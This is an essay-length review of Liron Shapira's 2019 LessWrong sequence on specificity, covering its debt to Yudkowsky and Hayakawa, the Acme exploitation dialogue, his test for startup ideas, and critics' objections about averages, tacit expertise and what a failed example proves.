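# Liron Shapira's specificity sequence: testing vague claims by asking for an example

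## Where the method came from and how it works

*Specificity: Your Brain's Superpower* is a sequence (LessWrong's term for a series of linked posts) by the entrepreneur Liron Shapira. He published it between September and November 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. Its main question, set out in the introduction, *Specificity* (2019), is "What's an example of that?" The specificity test consists of asking this question of someone who has made a general claim. For instance, if a manager promises to improve communication with the staff, the listener asks for one thing the manager would do differently next week. The example may be real or invented, but it must be a single case, not another generality.

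Shapira founded Relationship Hero, which went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator in the summer of 2017. In the introduction, he calls the skill an "open secret" among the people who read and write LessWrong. He told a commenter that he had wanted a reference page to link to whenever he asked someone to be specific. The best-known post, *The Power to Demolish Bad Arguments* (2019), is Part I of the sequence.

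### Yudkowsky, Hayakawa and the workshops

Most of the ideas are older than the sequence. Shapira draws mainly on two posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whose essays made up much of LessWrong's early content.

Yudkowsky's *The 5-Second Level* (2011) is about how to teach. He argues that "Be specific" is a poor instruction because it names the result without explaining how to get there, so he breaks the skill into steps. Someone starts to say "Red is a color", stops, and says instead that red is what that stop sign and that fire engine have in common. In between, the speaker has noticed that the first sentence was abstract, disliked the missing example enough not to let it pass, and started a practised routine for finding one. Yudkowsky suggests searching memory for a case that fits, inventing cases and discarding the poor ones, or asking what prompted the statement (perhaps someone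 was explaining red because somebody had just run a red light). He also admits to a habit of answering a boast with "Name three", which he picked up from Robert Asprin's comic fantasy novel *Another Fine Myth*.

Yudkowsky's second post, *Be Specific* (2012), adds a standard for how specific a claim must be. It opens at a 2011 Y Combinator event, where Paul Graham, the accelerator's cofounder, and a colleague questioned founders on stage. The founders of a matchmaking startup said that their software was "providing the better connections for people". Yudkowsky points out that this description also fits Facebook, and that it fitted Western Union in the days of telegrams. Another founder could not explain how his product differed from MixPanel, a rival service for measuring web traffic, and kept offering other facts, such as early revenue. It emerged only near the end that his customers could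 write their own code to track, for instance, only shoppers who had spent more than $200, which MixPanel allegedly did not allow.

To explain why the $200 shopper helps and the revenue does not, Yudkowsky borrows a distinction from logic. To find out whether every positive integer below 5, multiplied by 7, comes to less than 50, someone could deduce the answer from the general rules of arithmetic or write out 7, 14, 21 and 28 and look. Logicians call the second method model-checking. Yudkowsky proposes that an example is specific enough when the listener can use it to check the disputed point this way. Graham can then picture the shopper report and judge for himself whether the product is better, instead of taking the founder's word for it. Yudkowsky offers this as a guess and doubts that it is the full explanation. It is still the most useful idea in either post, because it makes the specificity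 an example needs depend on what is in dispute. The $200 shopper may settle whether the product differs from MixPanel without settling whether anyone would pay for it.

Both posts are based on the ladder of abstraction, which orders descriptions from concrete to general. According to the American journalism institute Poynter (2004), S. I. Hayakawa popularized the ladder in his 1939 book *Language in Action*. Wedding rings and baseball cards are at the bottom, and words like "freedom" are at the top.

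Yudkowsky thinks the picture needs a correction. In *Be Specific* he sorts days by weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), temperature (cool or hot) and timing (weekday or weekend), which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of day. Any subset of the 12 counts as a concept, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, concepts. "Sunny" lies above "sunny and cool" because it covers all of those days and more. "Weekend" lies neither above nor below "sunny". The structure is a lattice with many paths through it, so a person moving down from "sunny" has to choose between cool days, hot days, weekends and so on, and that choice matters for Shapira's method.

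The third influence is the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning skills. *Be Specific* was an appeal for teaching exercises on the Center's behalf, offering $50 for any suggestion the Center decided to test and $500 for any it adopted. At earlier camps, one instructor had tried a unit in which people named examples of a category, but it had not seemed to work. Yudkowsky reports that participants learned the skill anyway because the instructors kept asking them to be more specific. Shapira attended a workshop and says he had the same experience. This is thin evidence, since it rests on two people's impressions, with no measure of whether anyone reasoned better afterwards. Still, the experience may explain why Shapira teaches through dialogues and worked cases and gives few rules.

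### Down the ladder and back up

Shapira explains the mechanism in Part II, *How Specificity Works* (2019). Steve, a stock character in the sequence, says "Information should be free!" A friend asks whether he means digital socialism or digital libertarianism. That question moves the conversation up the ladder of abstraction, to words even harder to pin down than "information". Shapira would instead bring up his own paperback of *To Kill a Mockingbird* and ask Steve why he shouldn't have had to pay Amazon for it. Amazon charged a credit card $6.99 for the book and passed $1.15 to Harper Lee's estate. Steve now has to say whether something was wrong with that sale, and what.

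One paperback proves nothing about information in general, so Shapira's next step is to add more examples and look for what stays constant across them. He imagines various authors who want to write for a living, and supposes that each could still earn money without charging readers, perhaps by running ads on a blog. If the pattern holds, Steve can move back up to a general claim, for instance that books can be free to readers because writers have other ways to get paid.

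That claim may well be false (Shapira puts a question mark after the ads), but it is coherent in his sense, meaning that one can describe a situation in which it would hold. An opponent also knows how to attack it, by finding an author whom ads would not support.

The test is fairer when the person making the claim chooses the example. Shapira supplies the paperback example himself, but in the Part I dialogue about whether a company called Acme exploits its workers, he asks Steve for one. A commenter on *How Specificity Works* would have begun by asking Steve what he meant by information, because going straight to a concrete example is likely to bring in the questioner's own biases. That seems right, since Steve may have been thinking of publicly funded medical research, in which case a novel is a distraction. Shapira noticed something similar in the comments on the introduction. Whoever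 finds an example gains a good deal of power over the discussion, because everyone else will be too lazy to come up with another.

Shapira connects this to double crux, a discussion method that LessWrong readers would have known. A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would also change a person's mind about the main question. In a double crux, two people look for a crux they share. Suppose Steve would drop his slogan if free books left authors unable to earn a living, and his opponent would accept it if authors could still earn one. Whether authors could earn a living is then a crux for both of them, and they can investigate that instead of trading slogans. *The Power to Demolish Bad Arguments* treats clarifying what a claim means as the first step toward finding a shared crux.

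### Why a definition can fail where an example succeeds

Shapira thinks that asking for a definition is often the wrong way to clarify what someone means. He illustrates this with an exchange from Hayakawa that Yudkowsky had already quoted. Someone is asked what "red" means and says it is a color. Asked what a color is, they say it is a quality that things have, and the next question is what a quality is. Each answer is true but covers more things than the one before, so the questioner ends up further from understanding "red" than at the start. Hayakawa's better reply is to tell the questioner to look at the traffic light facing the stopped cars at an intersection, and then at the trucks in the fire station.

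Shapira uses "grounding" to mean explaining a term by pointing to concrete instances of it instead of to broader categories. In *How Specificity Works*, he uses fire as an example. The definition "rapid oxidation accompanied by heat and, usually, light" works for a reader who knows some chemistry. A reader who knows none can still ground the term by closing their eyes and describing the bright orange heat and light that comes from striking a match, can spread to what it touches, and lasts as long as there is wood and air. Shapira acknowledges that not every definition is a grounding, but he says that in daily life a grounding usually works as well as a precise definition, or better.

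Hayakawa's two examples explain "red" better than one would. A person who had seen only the traffic light could take "red" to mean round, electric or high off the ground, and the fire truck rules out most of those meanings. Grounding a word therefore depends on comparing cases, as does Shapira's treatment of free information.

A related technique is to replace a word with a description of what it refers to. Shapira takes it from another Yudkowsky post, *Replace the Symbol with the Substance*, which describes a baseball bat as a long, tapering wooden rod that a person can grip and swing. Shapira applies the technique to the college lecture, which he describes as a stage presentation of publicly available material by a professor who happens to work at the student's own institution. Students watch it in a set building at a set time, and it runs in a fixed order at a fixed speed, like television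 before YouTube. This description raises the questions of why students don't use the best material on the internet instead, and why they can't pause the lecture or speed it up. Shapira concludes that the lecture survives only because the word "lecture" protects it.

The exercise doesn't establish Shapira's conclusion, because a fresh description can raise questions that a familiar word had hidden but cannot show that the word keeps the practice going. One commenter argued that lectures might survive because they serve another purpose, such as showing employers that graduates can put up with boredom and other people's schedules. Shapira replied that society would settle on less wasteful signals if people were less ready to accept abstractions like "lecture", but he gave no evidence for this. His description is also slanted, since "stage presentation" implies a judgment and the description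 omits the student who raises a hand to ask a question. He also describes lectures in general, though describing a single lecture, on a named subject to a named class, would have followed his own method more strictly.

### Why people stay abstract

People seldom move down the ladder even though it helps, partly because it takes effort. Yudkowsky calls abstraction "a form of mental laziness" in *The 5-Second Level*. Shapira guesses that memory also plays a part, because the mind goes more easily from red to color than from red to a fire truck. He returns to the idea in *The Power to Draw Better* (2019), where he compares people to cats, whose claws are better for climbing up a tree than down. He suggests that human vision evolved to reduce a scene to a few simple forms, but not to turn those forms back into pencil strokes, which is why untrained people draw stick figures. The art teacher Betty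 Edwards gets around this by having students copy pictures upside down, so that they stop naming the parts and draw the lines in front of them.

A commenter who had taken Edwards's class confirmed that the results were dramatic. Another pointed out that many illustrators work the other way, starting with an axis, some ellipses or a posed skeleton and building it into a convincing figure. So a good abstract structure can lead to the details, which fits badly with the cat example. The whole account is psychological conjecture, and Shapira says in *How Specificity Works* that he is not sure what in the brain's architecture would explain the asymmetry.

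His second explanation is that being specific is risky. Moving up the lattice removes information, but moving down requires the speaker to choose what information to add. That choice may reveal something the speaker would rather hide, and it gives an opponent a definite claim to dispute. "Information should be free" could mean so many things that no particular objection clearly applies, whereas the claim that Amazon should not have charged $6.99 for a novel can simply be wrong. Vagueness also makes speakers sound cleverer, as when they discuss digital libertarianism instead of a paperback.

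Yudkowsky had already noticed that people use abstraction to persuade themselves. A founder who wants to believe in the company, but can't think of anything it does better than Facebook, falls back on the idea that it has smarter people or earlier funding. In *Be Specific*, Yudkowsky also cites George Orwell's remark that officials who bomb villages and drive out the inhabitants call it "pacification". The abstract word keeps listeners from picturing what happened, so they don't feel much about it.

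A speaker who is vague out of laziness will come up with an example once somebody asks, but one who is afraid of exposure will resist, which can look to the person asking just like having nothing to say. Shapira wrote under the introduction that, in his experience, finding an example is usually annoying but not strangely hard, unless something is wrong with the claim.

### The posts and their dates

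The sequence has an introduction and ten numbered parts, plus a companion post to Part V. At the end of Part X, Shapira announced that the next post, "The Power to Be Creative", was "coming soonish", but no post with that title is in the list of posts that link back to the introduction, which runs into 2026. *How to Frame Negative Feedback as Forward-Facing Guidance*, of 9 February 2020, is in that list. It isn't the continuation Shapira announced, so it is probably best to treat it as a related post and Part X, on drawing, as the end of the sequence. All the dates below are in 2019.

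- 2 September: *Specificity*, the introduction
- 2 September: *The Power to Demolish Bad Arguments*, Part I
- 3 September: *How Specificity Works*, Part II
- 4 September: *The Power to Judge Startup Ideas*, Part III
- 6 September: *Examples of Examples*, the companion to Part V
- 8 September: *The Power to Make Scientific Breakthroughs*, Part IV
- 12 September: *The Power to Solve Climate Change*, Part V
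- 12 September: *The Power to Understand "God"*, Part VI
- 16 September: *The Power to Be Emotionally Mature*, Part VII
- 23 September: *The Power to Teach Concepts Better*, Part VIII
- 28 September: *Is Specificity a Mental Model?*, Part IX
- 18 November: *The Power to Draw Better*, Part X

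## Shapira's case: a claim with no example may say nothing

Shapira thinks that many people who seem to be defending a claim haven't yet made one. *The Power to Demolish Bad Arguments* illustrates this with three versions of a conversation. In each, Steve opens by saying that Acme exploits its workers by paying them too little, and Shapira, who appears under his first name, gives a different reply.

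### Three replies to Steve

Shapira first replies with an argument from introductory economics, telling Steve that creating jobs does good at any wage because a company that hires people raises the demand for labor and pushes wages up across the economy. He thinks most people would take this for intelligent conversation. But he chose his rebuttal before he knew what Steve meant, assuming that basic economics would refute any version of the claim. If Steve had been thinking of unpaid overtime, the point about labor demand would not have answered him.

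In the second version, Shapira asks what "exploits" means. Steve quotes a dictionary definition, "to use selfishly for one's own ends." Shapira objects that every company under capitalism tries to maximize returns for its shareholders, and Steve replies that Acme has gone so far that it is ruining capitalism. Neither has learned anything about Acme by this point. Shapira blames himself for asking for a definition and for bringing up "capitalism", which gave Steve another broad term to argue with. He compares the loosely connected ideas of someone who barely understands a subject to a ball pit. Such a person can keep arguing for a long time by throwing whichever ball is nearest.

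The third time, he asks Steve to describe one worker Acme exploits, and Steve describes a single father who works so much that he never sees his children. The man barely makes minimum wage, gets no paid vacation, and won't be able to fix his car the next time it breaks down. Steve adds that Acme has thousands of workers like him and that its stock is worth $80 billion.

Shapira asks what this one man would be doing if Acme didn't exist. Steve says the man would have a different job, but can't say which, since that depends on his skills. Shapira reminds Steve that the story is his and he can make up any plausible detail. So Steve makes the man a cashier at McDonald's, with three weeks of paid vacation a year.

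This answer creates a problem for Steve, because McDonald's is still hiring in the world where Acme exists. The man would even face less competition for the job there, since Acme has hired some of the other applicants. If he works for Acme anyway, it looks as though Acme offered him something better. Steve replies that Acme tricked him with advertisements about flexible hours. Shapira then asks whether the man was choosing between $13 an hour with the vacation at McDonald's and $13 an hour without it at Acme, but with more freedom to set his own schedule. Steve agrees that it's something like that.

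Steve wouldn't drop the charge even if Acme told applicants plainly about the vacation, because he says Acme also preys on uneducated people who need cash quickly and plans to automate their jobs away. Shapira points out that neither complaint was in the story. The man loses only the vacation, which Shapira puts at perhaps 5% of his total compensation. That is about right, since three weeks is just under 6% of a year, or $1,560 for a 40-hour week at $13 an hour. The flexible schedule could easily be worth that much to a single father. Steve says maybe, but that's just one story. When asked for another, he thinks for a while and gives up. He says he doesn't know everything Acme does and just thinks it's a greedy company.

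Shapira deliberately set a low bar by asking Steve for just one example, invented if necessary, of what he was complaining about. Steve didn't have to show that the single father exists or that Acme has thousands like him, and Shapira wasn't looking for a contented Acme worker to use as a counterexample. If Steve had settled on the complaint that Acme's advertising tricks this man out of a dollar an hour, his claim would have been coherent, though it might still have been false. They could then have looked at what Acme and McDonald's pay.

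Readers disagreed about whether Steve had passed by the time he mentioned McDonald's. Shapira himself thinks he never got as far as refuting Steve, because he never found out what there was to refute.

Shapira's best argument for caring about specificity comes near the end of the post, where he imagines Acme's chief executive wanting to take Steve's advice. The executive can't tell from Steve's sentence whether to raise wages, add paid vacation, rewrite the company's advertisements or stop automating. Even an intelligent, honest and well-informed critic gives Acme nothing to act on until he says what he would change.

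### Too many meanings, or none

A missing example doesn't always mean that the speaker had nothing in mind. Shapira illustrates the milder of two outcomes with a map. Steve says that Oregon's coastline is too straight and that he wishes all coastlines were less straight so they could all have a bay. It would be silly to reply that bays are stupid. Shapira would zoom in on Coos Bay, which is on that coast, and ask whether its presence satisfies Steve or he still finds the coastline too straight. Nobody can predict his answer, so nobody knew what he meant. Steve may have a good complaint either way, but he has to say which one he means.

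In the worse outcome, the search for a meaning finds nothing. Shapira puts Acme in this group, along with some advice from Michael Seibel, then the chief executive of Y Combinator. Seibel had written on Twitter that successful founders would live better and leave more behind if they competed for "happiness and impact" instead of money and growth. He thought they should use a big company's reach to improve the world, rather than getting rich first and then starting a foundation. Shapira first read this as advice any founder could act on. Then he asked Seibel for an example, real or hypothetical, of a founder with a company worth over $1 billion who gave up revenue for impact.

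Shapira tried to supply the example himself. Elon Musk seemed to fit, since he founded the rocket company SpaceX to make human life possible on other planets, and the company was worth $33 billion by 2019. But Musk chose the problem first and designed the company around it, so his example doesn't help a founder who already has a company. Shapira then turned to Drew Houston of the file-storage company Dropbox, then worth $11 billion, and made three guesses at what Seibel would want from him. Houston could change Dropbox's mission, give 10% of its profits to fight hunger, or give every employee two months of paid vacation. Dropbox already described its mission as unleashing the world's creative energy, so Houston would need Seibel to say whether that counted as competing for impact and, if not, what was missing.

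The case is weaker than Shapira makes it sound. Giving away a tenth of the profits is a specific act, and so are the extra vacations. Seibel's advice has at least three possible meanings, so it is closer to the Coos Bay example than to a claim with no content. Shapira reports no answer from Seibel, so the exercise can't establish that Seibel had nothing in mind. It does show that a founder couldn't act on the tweets as written. Shapira is more careful elsewhere in the post, where he says that if no scenario comes to mind, *maybe* there isn't one.

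### A story about one customer

*The Power to Judge Startup Ideas* applies the same question to founders, all of whom, Shapira says, make the claim that they are going to make a lot of money. He asks them how they would give value to one specific user. Paul Graham had already listed "Having No Specific User In Mind" among 18 mistakes that kill startups, and Shapira ranks it first. He wants an answer in four parts, which he calls a Value Prop Story. His example is his own company, Relationship Hero, which sells relationship coaching:

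1. A specific person has a specific problem. A 23-year-old man can't get a date.
2. The person is already trying to solve it. He uses the dating app Tinder on his own.
3. The problem remains. His matches barely reply and the conversations are dull, so an hour a day on the app gets him one date every two months.
4. The product makes the person's life better. Coaches guide him through writing his messages, and he gets a date each week.

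Shapira made up this customer, and he says the man isn't typical of Relationship Hero's clients. The story only has to show that the company has at least one plausible use. He thinks a founder with a good idea can come up with such a story in five minutes at most.

Shapira says founders fail in two ways. Some answer in general terms, and others describe a user who would be no better off with the product than with what is already available. A commenter pointed out that only the first is a failure to be specific. A founder who describes a customer in detail, and then learns that a rival serves that customer better, has made a coherent claim that turned out to be wrong. The startup test is stricter than the one Steve faced because it also requires the product to beat the alternatives.

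Shapira's real example is Golden, a two-year-old company with $5 million in funding that wanted to be a better Wikipedia. He asked its founder, Jude Gomila, for one use of Golden that produced a better result than the same writing effort could have on an existing platform. Gomila replied with a list that included a thousand times as many topics, AI to compile knowledge, better citations and an activity feed. He also linked to Golden's articles on the bacterium *Cryobacterium* and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, for comparison with Wikipedia's. Shapira put the first two pairs of links in his post and left readers to judge.

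A commenter on the post suggested that one could draw some stories from Gomila's list, such as a reader who wants a more accurate source on an obscure topic. Shapira agreed. The best story he had heard for Golden was that it would host articles Wikipedia rejects as not "notable" enough, and he conceded that this passed his test.

Dropping the notability rule was the second item on Gomila's list. He had also given most of a Value Prop Story to a journalist four months earlier. In Tech Brew's *Say Hello to Wikipedia’s Younger, Tech-Savvier Sibling* (2019), he recalls that as an angel investor he struggled to find deep information on the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and complains that Wikipedia often removes material for lack of notability. The two complaints don't quite fit together, since CRISPR is notable enough for Wikipedia, but the story did have a specific person with a specific problem.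 His poor answer on Twitter was therefore only weak evidence about whether Golden had a use.

### How much a failed check proves

Shapira compares the Value Prop Story to a quick check on a calculator. Someone who has entered 583 × 772 can multiply the last digits, 3 × 2, and see whether the calculator's answer ends in 6, as the correct product, 450,076, does. The check is worth the two seconds it takes because a mistyped number will usually give a different last digit.

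The comparison works well for passing the test, since many wrong answers end in 6 and many bad companies can describe one happy customer. It works less well for failing, because an answer that ends in 4 is certainly wrong, but a founder who can't tell a story may simply have frozen. A commenter made that point about the founders Graham questioned on stage, and Shapira accepted it.

He also calls his check "extra-powerful" because so many startups fail it, about 80% of early-stage companies by his estimate. He introduces the figure as a guess, without a count, but later in the post uses it as if it were established. Even if most startups fail the check, it is informative only if they do worse than those that pass. If 80% of the eventual successes would have failed too, an investor would learn nothing from the result. Shapira doesn't compare the two groups, though he had started a blog to collect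 companies that fail.

This criticism weakens his statistics more than his advice to founders. He recommends doing the check before hiring engineers or building anything, and helping founders who fail it to find a story rather than dismissing them. The check takes only five minutes, so it is worth doing even if it only sometimes catches a real problem.

### The objection from better execution

Many startups seem to succeed without an original idea, by doing what their rivals do but better. One commenter imagined a company copying another's product, but with better design, hiring, advertising and customer support. He expected the copy to win, and gave bike sharing, food delivery, British banking startups and perhaps Facebook's defeat of MySpace as examples. No story told in advance would identify the winner, so the test would wrongly reject it.

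Another reader replied that good execution matters because customers feel it. Less downtime, for instance, means the product works when they want it, and a founder should be able to say so. The first commenter answered that this made the test too easy. If "our product will look better" counts as a story, every startup has one, and Golden could say that its articles will be better than Wikipedia's.

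Shapira agreed that most bad startups can tell a well-formed story in which the customer gains very little, so he changed the test to require that the customer be willing to pay an hour's wages every month for the product. Someone who earns $25 an hour would have to value it at $25 a month. Reddit is free, but Shapira thinks it would pass, because some of its users would pay that much if they had to. He also ruled out adding up many small gains. Golden couldn't pass by adding the gain from a slightly better article on *Cryobacterium* to the gains from a million others, because it needed one large gain for one person.

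The critic was not persuaded. He said a company that wins through advertising may give customers nothing extra, and a founder who is very capable in general might beat competitors without knowing how good they are. Shapira asked for an example of a company that planned to win on advertising, and said he couldn't think of one. As an investor, he often met extremely competent founders who had no story yet. He waited while they changed their idea and invested once a story emerged.

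That is a reasonable policy for someone who can wait, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Shapira measures a product's value against the best alternative the customer would have if the company didn't exist. For a second bike-sharing company, that alternative is the first company's bike, parked a few yards away, so the gain to any one rider may be tiny even if the second company ends up with the whole market. Shapira replies that better design or service sometimes produces a large gain for particular customers. But an investor wants to know which companies will manage that, and a founder can't settle the question by inventing a customer who would pay.

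### What became of Golden and Quixey

Golden did not replace Wikipedia. On 24 April 2024, ComplyAdvantage (2024), which sells data for detecting financial crime, announced that it had acquired Golden and would use its technology to extract data from more sources. Gomila became an adviser and board observer. According to Finovate's *ComplyAdvantage Acquires Knowledge Graph Creator Golden*, Golden had raised almost $60 million, and the companies did not disclose the sale price. Hartzer (2024), in *ComplyAdvantage Acquires Golden, Bolsters AI Capabilities in Financial Crime Intelligence*, reported that Golden would close its service to users by 15 May.

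This fits Shapira's doubts about Golden as a reference site, but it is very little evidence for the test, partly because he chose the example himself. He also says that a newly launched product will most likely get no users, so anyone who predicts failure for every startup will usually be right without asking any questions. And without the price, nobody outside the deal can tell whether the investors lost money. One commenter complained that predicting failure is of little use unless one can bet against startups, and that predicting success would be far more valuable. Shapira guessed that investing $10,000 in each of 30 hard-working founders with one strong story would return around 30% a year, but said it was hard to be sure.

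Shapira's own record includes Quixey, a search engine for phone apps that launched in 2009. A commenter reminded him that he had pitched it as Google for apps. The commenter had never believed in it, because a phone had room for about 100 apps, while he might visit 100 web pages in a few days. Even if there were a specific story about someone searching for an app, such searches wouldn't have produced much advertising revenue. Shapira replied that "Liron_2009 was super wrong", and that his judgment of startup ideas had improved.

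Quixey was worth $600 million by 2015, according to its home-town newspaper, the Mountain View Voice. It then reported disappointing revenue and tried to switch to advertising inside apps. The commenter's arithmetic may explain part of this, but Axios' *Behind the fall of Quixey* (2017) describes other troubles, including late technology, heavy spending and a dispute with its main investor, the Chinese company Alibaba. Quixey believed that Alibaba owed it about $37 million under a commercial contract. It settled for $10 million in cash and a $30 million loan whose terms in effect let Alibaba veto new investment, which it did in early 2017. Nobody could have learned any of this from a story about one person looking for an app, and Quixey also shows that a company can lack a business even when its customer is easy to imagine.

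### Definite plans for the climate

In *The Power to Solve Climate Change*, Shapira moves from companies to public problems. He borrows a distinction from investor Peter Thiel's book *Zero to One*. People with a definite attitude expect a particular future and work toward it, while people with an indefinite attitude expect things to get better or worse without knowing how. Shapira says being specific is basically the same as being definite.

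Shapira uses Tesla as his model of a definite plan. In 2006 Elon Musk published the steps: build a sports car, use the money to build an affordable car, use that money to build a cheaper one, and provide solar power along the way. Shapira also lists Y Combinator's call for startups that remove carbon from the air, and Project Drawdown's ranking of 80 solutions, in which he was surprised to find refrigerant management at the top and nuclear power only 20th. He includes the United Nations climate convention because it sets targets for each country, although he admits that it has no way to enforce them.

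He counts personal carbon cuts as indefinite. If one person emits less, he argues, companies and governments can get away with emitting more. Where a government enforces a national limit, planting an extra tree may just let some company pollute more that year. Without a limit, a few people's efforts are too small to matter. He compares such people to taxpayers who try to fix the budget deficit by voluntarily paying extra.

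Shapira thinks paying others to cut emissions is somewhat better, but still a bad deal. The startup Wren charged the average American about $24 a month to offset their emissions, or $288 a year. For 250 million adults that comes to $72 billion a year, and he suspects that building political support for spending the money publicly would be faster than collecting it one person at a time. Yet a Wren customer knows exactly what to pay and to whom, while Shapira's preferred plan is vaguer because he doesn't say whose vote would change or how.

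A commenter objected that Shapira had confused being specific with being right. Advice to wash clothes in cold water says exactly what to do, and the page Shapira quotes gives the savings as up to 500 pounds of carbon dioxide a year for two loads a week. The reasoning behind the advice may be mistaken, but it isn't vague. The Paris Agreement had no concrete plan for how any country would reach its target, but Shapira had put the framework behind it on the definite list. The commenter warned that "specificity" was becoming a word for whatever Shapira approved of.

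Shapira replied that the link from cold water to a smaller personal footprint is definite, but the link from smaller footprints to a solved climate problem is not. He also agreed that the sequence was losing focus and said he would probably move some of the material out. His distinction doesn't save the argument, because his case against the second link is an economic prediction about how other people and governments will respond, and other readers disputed the economics. One asked who would fly more because he flew less, when emitting carbon costs nothing anyway. Shapira conceded that the effect is weak where governments set no limit, but argued that political coordination or new technology would still achieve more for the same effort.

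The same reader thought that personal cuts might change cultural norms and, through them, politics. Shapira called this view indefinite, but he also said that the chain of events it describes "won't actually happen". He could say that only if the claim was clear enough to be false. Another commenter gave two examples: activists boycotted aerosol cans before governments banned the ozone-damaging chemicals in them, and buyers with guilty consciences helped Toyota's Prius and later Tesla. Shapira answered that Tesla's plan had not relied on any such step, and that he would rather not work out whether people's self-deception helps society. He did not respond to the aerosol example.

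## The critics' case and where the two sides part

Most of Shapira's critics agreed that people should give more examples, but disagreed with him about what it means when someone can't. They argued mainly about Steve. In the version they read, Steve complained about Uber, and the single father was an Uber driver. Shapira later changed the company to Acme.

### Does a missing example show that a claim is empty?

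One commenter thought Steve had passed the test halfway through the conversation. If he needed only one example, he had it as soon as he brought up the job at McDonald's. From then on, the two were arguing about whether the claim was true. Shapira replied that Steve would have passed if he had stood by that comparison, but that it wasn't really the point he wanted to make. He added that listeners couldn't tell what Steve's claim covered and might disagree, for instance, about whether it would still apply if Uber paid every driver a flat $15 an hour.

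That is a fair complaint about Steve's sentence, but one example wouldn't answer it. Steve would have to say where exploitation stops, and most people can't do that even for words they use well, such as "rude". Shapira admitted that there is a gray area and said it was up to him to decide when a claim was clear enough for him to understand. The commenter replied that coherence, in this sense, depends on the listener, and warned against calling a claim false because one doesn't understand it.

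Another commenter thought Steve had picked a weak example. Without Uber, the man might have been driving a taxi, which the commenter said paid better. Shapira's answer to the McDonald's example was that the man could still work there. That answer fails for taxis if Uber has taken their passengers and the taxi job has disappeared or now pays less. A better comparison might therefore have survived Shapira's questions, and Steve's failure to think of one is evidence more about him than about Uber. This problem is harder to see in the revised dialogue, because an invented company has no obvious rival whose jobs it destroyed.

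A later LessWrong post, *If all trade is voluntary, then what is "exploitation?"* (2024), gives the example that Steve never found. It quotes the Acme dialogue and agrees with Shapira that nothing in Steve's story shows exploitation. In the post's expanded version, Acme makes the worker, Bob, drive an hour every week to a meeting where he raises his hand to prove that he has worked. Once a month he must wear a particular brand of tuxedo, which costs at least $5,000, and he is still paying for it. If he is a minute late, he loses half a day's wages. Acme gains almost nothing from these rules, and Bob accepts them because otherwise he would have no job. The post defines exploitation as using a stronger bargaining position to impose heavy burdens on someone for a small benefit to oneself.

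If that definition is right, Shapira's question about what the man would do if Acme didn't exist can give the wrong answer. The post describes a factory that pays $5 an hour in a region where most other jobs are farm labor at $2. The factory won't buy a $1,000 piece of equipment that would cut the risk of injury by 10%. The post calls this exploitation even though the workers are better off than they would be without the factory. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held a similar view. In a 1988 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that exploitation can occur without harming the exploited person's interests and despite their fully voluntary consent. Shapira's question assumes that exploitation must leave the worker worse off, which Steve might have wanted to dispute.

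Bob's story didn't settle what "exploitation" means either. One reader of the 2024 post preferred to call a trade exploitative when it reduces a society's ability to generate wealth. Another thought the word already had a clear ordinary meaning, which is profiting disproportionately from someone whose alternatives are poor.

Some people also know things they can't easily put into words. A reviewer of the sequence, who had interviewed about 20 such people, argued that much expertise consists of loose associations built up through practice, and that pressing for details too soon can keep people from expressing it. When the reviewer helped the designer Malcolm Ocean describe his craft, they began with the sentence "Design is not just for unlocking doors, but for creating new doorways." They came up with several vague sentences like this before trying to name the elements of good design.

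Shapira replied by asking whether the reviewer agreed that Michael Seibel should have been clearer in his tweets to founders. He has a point about Seibel, who was giving public advice, but this doesn't answer the argument about experts. He could have said that such experts can often give good examples. A designer who can't explain what makes a door handle good can usually point to a good one. The objection is stronger against asking for definitions, which Shapira advises against anyway.

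How much a failed test proves depends on how often people with sound claims fail it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all claims are empty and that 90% of the empty ones fail. If 10% of the sound claims fail too, Bayes' rule gives

P(empty | fail) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90.

If half of the sound claims fail instead of a tenth, perhaps because the speakers are nervous or inarticulate, the probability that a failed claim is empty drops to 0.64. The listener started at 0.50, so has learned little. A pass is more reliable, because a claim that passes has a 10% chance of being empty if a tenth of sound claims fail, and about a 17% chance if half do. Shapira writes as if few sound claims fail, but he gives no evidence for that.

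### Do claims about averages need examples?

A commenter on Part I invented two characters to show how the test might mislead. Mel, a meta-meta-analyst, knows about medicine or schools from summaries of many studies but has never treated a patient or visited a classroom. Sophia demands specifics. If she makes Mel invent a patient, she can easily find fault with the details and feel that she has won, even though Mel is right about patients in general. The commenter thought Sophia's beliefs might get worse over time if she talked mostly to people worth learning from.

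Shapira replied that he was asking for an example, not hunting for counterexamples. If a general claim has 900 examples and 100 counterexamples, he wants to see one of the 900. This deals with the worry that every generalization has exceptions, but averages raise a different problem.

The commenter's test case was the economist Robin Hanson's claim that medical insurance does not, on average, make people healthier. No single patient's case could establish this, because the evidence comes from counting many outcomes. Shapira wrote an imaginary conversation in which Hanson easily passes the test by describing a 50-year-old man who takes a job because it comes with insurance. The man stays healthy for ten years, then has a heart attack at 60 and gets a double bypass. Without insurance he would have had the same operation and paid for it over the next few years, so his health would have been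 the same. Shapira then accepts that the claim is coherent and is ready to hear the evidence.

The commenter would have chosen a different patient, Alice, who sees a doctor about minor symptoms because she is insured. The symptoms would have cleared up without treatment, but at the doctor's she catches an antibiotic-resistant infection that lowers her life expectancy. Insurance leads Alice to get more treatment, whereas in Shapira's story it changes only how the patient pays. The harm from that extra treatment must cancel out the good it does elsewhere. If insurance added a year to 100 lives and took a year from 100 others, the average effect would be zero, but none of those 200 people would be an example of no effect. An example can therefore make Hanson's claim clear while suggesting the wrong reason for it.

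Another commenter used snakes to illustrate the general problem. Someone who hears "king cobra, black mamba" contrasted with "boa constrictor, anaconda" will think of venom. But the speaker might just as well mean that the first two live in Asia and Africa and the others in the Americas.

Shapira asked for a claim that Mel could rightly make without being able to give an example. He said Mel didn't need to have an example ready and could follow the references back to an individual study. The commenter offered John Hattie's book *Visible Learning*, which condenses more than 800 meta-analyses of school education. The commenter was partway through the book and had not yet come across an example, but still found it trustworthy. A reader could trace a finding back to one child's questionnaire, but this would add time to a book that is already slow to read.

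Shapira then conceded that Mel might fail to think of an example and offer a causal model instead. In that case, Shapira said, he would probably come up with an example himself within a minute. He also said that anyone who talks about having a causal model is probably more advanced than the people his test will catch. He had aimed the post at the average untrained arguer, and at moments when people notice that their own thinking is too vague.

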